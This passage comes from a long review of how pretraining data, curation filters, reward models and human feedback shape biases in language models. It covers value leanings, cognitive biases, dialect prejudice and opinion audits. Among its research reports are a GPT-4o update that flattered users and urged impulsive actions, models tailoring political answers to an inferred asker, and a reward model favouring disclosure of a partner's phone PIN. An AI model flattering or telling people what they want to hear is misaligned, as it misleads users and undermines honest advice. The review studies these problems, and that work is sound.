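They also calculated what reward would turn one model into the other. Because reinforcement learning ideally scales probabilities in proportion to e^(r/τ), a word with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama needs a reward of τ × ln(q/p), plus a constant. On its own this ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

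score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a 5% chance and Llama gives it 50%. The score is 0.275 × 2.30, or 0.63. A meaningless token scores almost zero if its chance under Llama is only one in a billion, even if it is a thousand times as likely there as under Gemma. Of the about 85,500 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

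### How much feedback it takes to close the gap

The main experiment tested whether preference data could remove the difference. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in pairs, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and data within each pair. They trained one pair on Skywork, a public set of about 77,000 preferences, and the others on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a second set, Unified Feedback.

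With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models' word rankings was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps. The Gemma model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for words like "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and "compromises". The rankings then settled, but a gap remained. Across all the runs, the size of the gap depended on the amount of data and little on its source, and the gap largely disappeared at around 100,000 pairs.

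Two further results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs of the other data. They also examined a Llama and a Gemma reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and the two still differed strikingly. However, that team's method includes a term that preserves the model's ability to generate text, and this term may also have preserved the model's leanings. No one has trained the same models on the same 630,000 pairs without it.

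The researchers themselves trained only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, apparently with a single run per condition. They started from versions that Meta, Google and Alibaba had already tuned, so some of the persistent difference could come from the companies' feedback rather than from the web. However, the purely pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same split. The experiment also tested one-word answers, which differ greatly from ordinary use. The group's earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but the researchers did not train an assistant with these reward models to see whether it would give more individualistic advice.

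A more ordinary explanation for why the gap lasted is that preference datasets consist mostly of requests for help, and few raters have to choose between love and freedom. If the data seldom bears on a value, training is unlikely to change it much. A few hundred pairs written about that value might change it more than 100,000 general ones, as the 80 answers in PALMS suggest, but Christian and colleagues did not try this.

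Developers can't easily avoid a base model's leanings by building the reward model on a different base model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that results can degrade significantly when the reward model and the language model it is used to train come from different lineages. If they share a lineage, the reward model gives higher scores to outputs that reflect those leanings, and the penalty for straying from the starting model also helps keep them in the finished assistant.

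### Swapping the instruction data

A similar experiment examined errors of reasoning. People judge a treatment with a 90% survival rate more favorably than an equivalent one with a 10% death rate, and language models show many such cognitive biases. To find out where these biases come from, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, which are collections of prompts with answers to imitate. Tulu-2 consists of curated conversations, and Flan contains more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds. Models that share a dataset should resemble each other if biases come from the instruction data, while models that share a base should do so if biases come from the base model.

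The researchers tested 32 biases by asking the model each question with and without a misleading element. To test anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, they began one version by asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% to some purpose. The difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1, is the bias score. The 32 scores together form a profile of the model.

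| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction dataset | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score measures how much closer models are to their own group than to the other, with a maximum of 1. Grouping by base model worked better, and did so again for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained in full. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

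The ranking of the two causes is convincing, but the base model explains less than the paper's title implies. Bias profiles from the same base were only about 11% closer together than profiles from different bases, and the silhouette score was low (0.104). Changing the random seed altered some biases considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the effect attributed to "pretraining" could come from those differences as well as from the pretraining text.

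Fine-tuning also made more than small adjustments. The table shows each model's scores before and after its developers first fine-tuned it. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes.

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
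| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both base models started with bias scores near zero, and large biases appeared only after fine-tuning, but a base model may score near zero just because it doesn't answer the questions sensibly. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, the direction of the certainty effect and of the first kind of belief bias mostly stayed the same, so instruction data seems to bring out a tendency that the base model already has. The experiment shows that ordinary curated data leaves these biases largely in place, but it doesn't test data written to correct them.

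### Choosing which web text to keep

Most developers already curate the web text they use for pretraining. *AboutMe* (2024) tested two common kinds of filter. One is a classifier that scores a page by its resemblance to text chosen as high quality, and the other is a set of hand-written rules. Other filters remove pages that contain words on a block list or that a classifier rates as toxic.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which models trained on text filtered to remove harmful content produced less harmful output but were slightly worse at predicting text. Christian and colleagues cite more recent studies in which filtering made models harder to misuse.

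Other recent experiments suggest that filtering is often not worth the loss of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) investigated whether writing about misbehaving AI teaches models to misbehave. Adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI helped, but also removing the existing discussion of AI brought little or no further benefit. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that using no filter can be best when developers are short of text. It also cites research arguing that pretraining on toxic text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behavior easier to remove in later training. That fits the guess in the PALMS paper that curated answers work by selecting among what the model has already learned.

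Filters also carry their designers' judgments. The person who picks a filter's examples of good writing acts much like a rater, but on a far larger scale and before any rater has seen the model. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter, which had learned what counts as quality from Wikipedia, books and news, favored schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports. Its scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer Prize, according to *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers. A filter like this therefore narrows the range of writers and does little to correct shared errors.

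Dialect provides the most detailed evidence. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 public pretraining datasets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. They used a classifier to find documents in which it predominates:

| Dataset | Share of documents classed as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
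| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 with its block list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu, restricted to educational pages | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 allow the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the block list was applied. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classed as African American Language. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 of them gave lower average scores to African American Language than to the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of quality, so a preference for encyclopedic text doesn't explain the whole pattern.

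These shares are rough because the classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so part of what the block list removed was probably junk. The list also removed some text that the annotators considered stereotyped, as its designers would have wanted. But the annotators judged that about a quarter of the remaining texts still reinforced stereotypes, though they agreed little on which ones. Some of the text was advertising in which companies imitated the dialect. Loosening the filters would therefore restore stereotyped and imitated speech as well as real speech.

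Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined how four filters treat mentions of social groups in web text. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a block list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender), as well as 61% of those that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, so the problem depends on the filter. Because the percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they do not show how often such mentions disappear from web text as a whole.

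Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. One toxicity filter had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The researchers chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary flagged text is probably lower. The result still suggests that people who could weigh the harm of removing a text would remove much less than the filters did.

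These three audits of writers, dialects and social groups show a bias in the data but not its effect on a model's answers, because none of them involved training models on the filtered and unfiltered text. However, Ouyang and colleagues cite research in which efforts to reduce toxicity also made models worse at handling text from underrepresented groups.

### Reduced, left or replaced

The effect of curation depends on the kind of bias:

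| Kind of bias | Effect of curation |
|---|---|
| Toxic language | Reduced by the 80 targeted answers; reduced by InstructGPT's general feedback only when the prompt asked for respect |
| Popular misconceptions | Greatly reduced in the largest model |
| Stereotypes about groups | Partly replaced by new ones after targeted answers; not measurably reduced by general feedback |
| Leanings towards agency or communion | Narrowed between Llama and Gemma with about 100,000 pairs; left between Llama and Qwen |
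| Cognitive biases | Mostly left, and in some cases brought out, by general instruction data |
| Underrepresentation of some writers and dialects | Made worse by many filters |

Curated data helped most where it addressed the bias directly and the web text already contained better answers. PALMS's writer had explicit positions to follow, and InstructGPT's raters could reward a true answer over a myth. General feedback mostly didn't change behavior it didn't address. If a company hires pharmacists to correct its model's drug advice, their labels are therefore unlikely to change what the model associates with women or Muslims. To change those associations, the company has to decide what the model should say instead. It also has reason to test for new stereotypes as well as the old ones, since the tuned GPT-3 developed some.

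## Audits of released models before and after human feedback

Most of the controlled experiments used small models or training runs made for research, whereas audits test the models that companies release. If the base model is public, auditors ask it and the tuned version the same questions and attribute the difference in answers to tuning. If it isn't, they often compare the tuned model's answers with people's survey answers.

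Comparing a model before and after human feedback gives much weaker evidence of the feedback's effect than a controlled experiment. Meta, for example, turned the Llama 3.1 base model into its Instruct version through several rounds of imitating written answers, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several generated answers as training examples) and DPO (Tam, 2026, *The Neutral Mask*). A difference between the versions could come from the written answers, the raters, the raters' instructions or the training method. The feedback may also not be human. Of the four chat models studied in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), only Llama 2 Chat had learned from people's preferences, while the other three had learned from GPT-4's.

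### One base model, two tuning recipes

An audit comes closer to an experiment when two developers have tuned the same base model. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one tuned by Meta and the other with Tülu 3, a published set of data and methods. They asked each version whether fact-checked claims were true, and varied the job of the person who had posted the claim, such as line cook or accountant.

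Tuning with Tülu 3 made the model about 0.8 percentage points more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job. Meta's tuning produced no such shift. An auditor who had only the Tülu 3 version might have attributed the shift to tuning in general rather than to that recipe. More than half of the shift was already present after the model had been trained to imitate example conversations, before any training on preferences.

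AlDahoul and Zaki also measured how much tuning changed the model's response to irrelevant details, such as the star sign of the person posting. They counted the job effect only because it was larger than those changes. Few audits include this check. In October 2026 they tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and none was more doubtful of people with lower-status jobs. The base versions of those models are not public, so the result doesn't show how tuning affected them.

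### Whose survey answers a model matches

The best-known audit of opinions is older. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of the US public. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The score for one question is

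1 − d / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and d is the average number of places along the scale that probability would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose the options run from "a great deal" to "not at all" in four steps, and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0. The table shows average scores for one base model and one tuned model from each company.

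| Political group | OpenAI, base (davinci) | OpenAI, tuned (text-davinci-003) | Change | AI21, base (j1-grande) | AI21, tuned (v2 beta) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 | 0.805 | 0.778 | −0.027 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 | 0.800 | 0.780 | −0.020 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 | 0.810 | 0.804 | −0.006 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 | 0.786 | 0.788 | +0.002 |
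| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 | 0.780 | 0.782 | +0.002 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched every political group, including liberals, less well than the base model did. The match worsened least for liberals, so they became the tuned model's closest match. AI21's models show the same relative tilt towards liberals on a much smaller scale. Income followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's base model best matched people earning under $30,000 a year, and the tuned model best matched those earning $100,000 or more.

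Part of the general decline comes from confidence, since text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99% on most questions. If a group splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.6, while one that gives each answer half the time scores 0.9. The measure therefore favors models that spread probability across the options, which may be why Ada, one of the smallest base models, had the highest score with all five political groups. The decline is still a real finding, because a model that reports 99% approval of Joe Biden misrepresents even Democrats. But a base model's high score is weak evidence that it had learned what the public thinks.

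Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups the tuned OpenAI models matched best resemble the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young, college-educated, and White or Southeast Asian. They warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. The results for people over 65 support this caution. InstructGPT had almost no raters of that age, and the tuned models matched the group poorly, but so did the base models, which had no raters.

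Ryan and colleagues found similar shifts using 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, and 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterwards. Its answers were already closer to Americans' than to Jordanians' or Chinese respondents', and tuning widened the gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. Tuning did not significantly change how close its answers were to Americans' relative to Germans' or Australians'. The models trained on GPT-4's preferences shifted in the same direction, so the nationality of a model's own raters can't fully explain the shift. GPT-4 may have passed on preferences from its own human feedback, or the example conversations may have caused the shift.

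### Are the answers stable enough to measure?

Critics of these audits object that a multiple-choice question forces a model to take a position it might not take otherwise, and that a different prompt could produce a different position. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and option orders, and the results held, but they did not vary who was asking.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three political questionnaires. With no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three. The study then added one sentence about the asker to 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most.

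| Asker | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was an academic auditor, each model's figure changed by no more than 5 points. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat an unnamed asker as a liberal researcher, and that the usual lean comes partly from tailoring answers to that person. They report that when models had to choose the answer an unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. This evidence is ambiguous, because a model with a left-leaning default might simply give its own answer. The effect of the Republican asker is much harder to dispute, and it fits the finding that raters often reward agreement. However, the study had no base models, so it cannot show that feedback created the effect.

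Tam had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics or history, instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The base model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. It completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, while the Instruct version described the policy neutrally. Tam found the Instruct version balanced throughout, and argues that the left lean in other studies may come from questions that don't allow a balanced answer. The 84 prompts can't test that explanation because none was multiple choice. But they show that tuning taught this model a neutral style, which a multiple-choice survey would miss.

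The best answer to the objection that a model's positions are an effect of the question format is to use several formats and keep only the positions that stay consistent across them. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. They asked nine models about each post in five multiple-choice formats and two open-ended ones, in which the model wrote a reply or a comment. They discarded a model's position on a post if its answers conflicted. Most models still tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, so format alone does not explain some of their positions.

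A survey score is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will tell a particular user. The change measured between two versions given the same prompts is more reliable, but it applies only to that kind of prompt.

### Stereotypes by name and by dialect

Feedback can also change what a model says about a group without changing how it treats members of that group. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American Language and in standard English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". The prompt never mentioned race. For each version, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the speaker. They compared these associations,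 which they called covert, with the overt ones they obtained by asking explicitly about African Americans.

The study compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to examine the effect of human feedback. The table shows the average favorability of the five adjectives most strongly associated with the group, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The intervals are approximate, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

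| Association | GPT-3, no feedback | GPT-3.5, with feedback | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt (race named) | −0.22 | 1.05 | +1.27 | +0.85 to +1.68 |
| Covert (dialect only) | −1.15 | −1.03 | +0.12 | −0.34 to +0.58 |

The top overt adjectives changed from "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy" to "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". The covert list still included "lazy" and "dirty". Feedback may have improved the covert associations a little, but much less than the overt ones. GPT-3.5 was also a newer model, so changes in its pretraining could have contributed to both results.

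Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to hide racism. A simpler explanation is that raters can see an insult to a named group and mark it down, but a single chatbot reply rarely reveals what the model associates with a dialect. These associations could still do harm. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted speakers of African American Language 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1%. Those figures pool models with and without feedback, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback.

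Tuning can also widen the gap between groups while improving accuracy for all of them. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Nigerian and Indian English, and had them guess the secret word. The base version of Mistral 7B was right about 8% of the time for all three. After one developer trained it on example conversations, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. The largest gap for any tuned model was 17.1 points. Later preference training changed little. However, a model that is nearly always wrong can't show a large gap, so the base model may already have handled American English better and lacked only the ability to play the game.

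### Biases in reward models

Reward models are a more direct record of preference data than finished chatbots, and many are public. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They then used software to rewrite every item in African American Language and tested the models again. All 17 picked the better response less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model favored refusing a request for a partner's iPhone PIN in the original wording, but favored the response that gave a PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

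All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than the version rewritten in African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But people in an earlier study had rated the naturalness of the rewriting software's output only 3 out of 5, so the models may have been penalizing odd text. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. Those pairs were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a problem than the higher scores for mainstream English.

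The reward models favored replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Some speakers of the dialect may also prefer such replies, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect.

Average scores can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a study first released as *Misaligned by Reward*, tested 27 models on pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. One popular reward model, Skywork-8B, preferred the stereotype in 51% of pairs overall, which looks neutral. Converting its scores for each category to percentages gives a different picture:

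| Type of stereotype | Pairs in which Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 scored gender stereotypes significantly higher than their opposites, and none did the reverse. On race, the models split evenly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data counteracts racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and jobs. That is plausible, but they did not test the base models, and a reward model's base model family predicted how well it avoided racial and religious stereotypes better than its benchmark rank did.

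The results depend on the test and the prompt as well as the model. ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models the researchers studied most closely, but it was almost evenly balanced between male and female versions on a second test, which swaps "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence cut Skywork-8B's preference for male versions on that test from 73% to 61%. Models can also go too far in avoiding stereotypes. InternLM2-7B chose an irrelevant sentence over a coherent but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, although this preference reversed when the researchers changed the prompt.

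Reward models also represent the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) finds that steering the models is not enough to fix this.

A bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the chatbot trained with it. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model for Starling, one of the four chat models they studied, to score countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched how favorably Americans had rated the same countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). Yet the chatbot ranked countries much as its base model did, probably because such questions seldom came up in training.

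### Do raters like the word "nuanced"?

Readers often notice that chatbots overuse certain words, and some blame the raters. To test this, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

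Juzek and Ward then checked whether raters like the overused words, which few audits do. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. The participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were similar in length and content, but one contained many more of the overused words. After the researchers removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favored the abstract with more of these words.

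The study reports the 52.4% preference for wordier abstracts as highly significant, but its main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this, but its reported significance comes from comparing the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so it could be chance. In pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, only 46.6% of ratings favored that abstract.

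Even if the preference is real, it looks too weak to explain the overuse. A preference of 52.4% implies a reward gap of about 0.10. In the standard formula, with τ at 0.25, that gap would multiply the odds of the preferred abstract by about 1.5, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. This calculation is rough because the raters judged whole abstracts, not single words, but something else in Llama's tuning, such as the written answers it imitated, may have contributed more than the raters. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely because no one has linked those other steps to word overuse, but their comparison can't separate the effects of those steps from the effect of the raters' feedback.

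### Where audits and experiments agree

Both kinds of study find that feedback mostly changes what raters can see and are asked to judge. Hofmann's contrast between race and dialect resembles the result for InstructGPT, where feedback improved answers about common myths but did not measurably reduce stereotypes. Both kinds of study also find that much of a model's behavior comes from its base model. Christian and colleagues showed this for values by training different base models on identical preferences, and in the audits of countries and racial stereotypes, results also grouped by base model.

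Audits disagree about whether human feedback reduces overt stereotypes. In OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 when the prompt gave no instruction, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found a large improvement in GPT-3.5. But OpenAI measured how strongly a model preferred one sentence of a pair, while Hofmann's team measured how flattering the model's adjectives were. GPT-3.5 may also have been trained on more feedback about race.

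The audits can also make raters' identities seem more influential than experiments have found them to be. When researchers tuned models on the ratings of one demographic group at a time, the results differed only slightly. A released model's liberal lean could therefore come more from the written answers or the company's guidelines than from its raters' politics. AlDahoul and Zaki could narrow down the cause in Tülu 3 because its developers had released the model at every stage of tuning. For most commercial models, auditors have only the final version.

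## Company and contractor reports on how feedback is collected

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew who the raters were and what instructions they had. Companies seldom publish such details about their raters, so outsiders learn about commercial practice mainly from leaked documents, contractors who talk to journalists, and companies' explanations after something has gone wrong.

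### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user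 ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

An extra signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.7 points higher overall. At one third, the two replies tie, and at 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI did not give the real weights.

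Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares reactions to different versions, and they seemed to like it. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has internal experts spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style, and the experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

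The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad. Testing it on more users would have helped little. If the average correlation between users' errors is only 0.1, both a thousand users and a million users are equivalent to about ten independent votes, according to the formula for effective votes that Kohli used.

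OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well, so in Coyne's terms they were extending the designers' judgment, not acting as authorities on psychology. The users weren't mistaken about what they liked, but a thumbs-up records that a reply pleased someone, not whether months of such replies would be good for her. The same person may reward a flattering reply when it arrives and complain about the flattery a few days later. User feedback was also among the signals that convinced OpenAI, within two days of the full release, that something was wrong.

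One case also can't show how much weight to give testers' unease in general, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers are uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that made testers uneasy would then have a 23% chance of a serious flaw. That may justify another week of testing, but not scrapping the update.

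OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. This is closer to giving testers a veto than more weight in an average. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help in cases like the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues studied, where customers eventually discover that the product lacks the feature they wanted. It would help less when users never learn that the advice was bad.

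### Contractors who read other people's conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based partly on leaked documents, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real users' prompts to ChatGPT, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rate and critique the replies, and unlike the users, they are not the people a reply might flatter. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were human.

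Raters in most training experiments said which response they preferred or how good it seemed to them. On Project Lily, by contrast, the company has decided in advance that flattery is a fault, and it wants contractors to apply that standard. Contractors also have less reason than the user to enjoy a reply that agrees with the user. If Shapira and colleagues are right that feedback is more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, separating the two roles should reduce the sycophancy. However, contractors know only what the user typed, so they can tell that a reply to someone leaving a job is gushing, but not whether leaving is a good idea.

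Contractors who read users' prompts don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading their prompts. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### When the human rater asks a chatbot

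Companies pay contractors for judgments that a language model could not supply, but some contractors have used language models for the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors working for OpenAI on several projects. According to one document, such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. All three contractors said that reviewers may not use AI in their work, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One said this happens all the time. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

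Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which places professionals with AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

At Lambert's prices, a company pays at least a hundred times too much when a human rater passes on a chatbot's opinion. A larger problem is that raters who consult the same chatbot make the same mistakes, like the non-experts who shared a misconception about drugs. If three of five raters copy the chatbot's choices, they form the majority on every question, and Dawid and Skene's procedure would rate them as perfectly reliable. A company that measures quality by agreement could therefore promote raters who break its rules by using a chatbot.

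Contractors who used a chatbot to rate answers would pass on its biases as well as its mistakes. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favored sycophantic answers much more often than people did. If contractors on a project meant to reduce flattery relied on such a judge without disclosing it, their ratings could encourage flattery instead.

Contractors who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. A document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly, and they are not allowed to tell contractors what made them suspicious. The first two signs appear only in written work. When a contractor only chooses between two responses, reviewers have little to check except the time taken, and a specialist may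 be quick because she knows the answer. Some accusations are probably wrong. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the data company Scale AI kept spreadsheets that labeled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and other files named people it had "mistakenly banned".

### Bad ratings on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox about sabotaging the work by choosing responses at random without reading them or by deliberately picking the worst one. Cox does not link this contractor to OpenAI. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

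The Bradley-Terry formula supports that guess up to a point. Suppose honest raters choose the better of two responses 75% of the time, so that the fitted reward gap is 1.10, and saboteurs supply some share of the labels:

| Share of labels from saboteurs | Reward gap if they choose at random | Reward gap if they always choose the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
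| 20% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 0.62 | −0.20 |

Random choices shrink the gap but never reverse it. Deliberately bad choices reverse it once they make up more than a third of the labels, which is more than one person could supply in a project of hundreds. Small specialist projects are more vulnerable to sabotage. If three doctors supply all the ratings on rare diseases, one saboteur provides a third of the labels. In the reward models that Puri and Prakash trained, harmful medical labels also made judgments on other subjects worse.

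Questions with known answers would quickly expose a rater who always picks the worse response, but one who does it only on bad days is harder to tell from an honest but mediocre rater.

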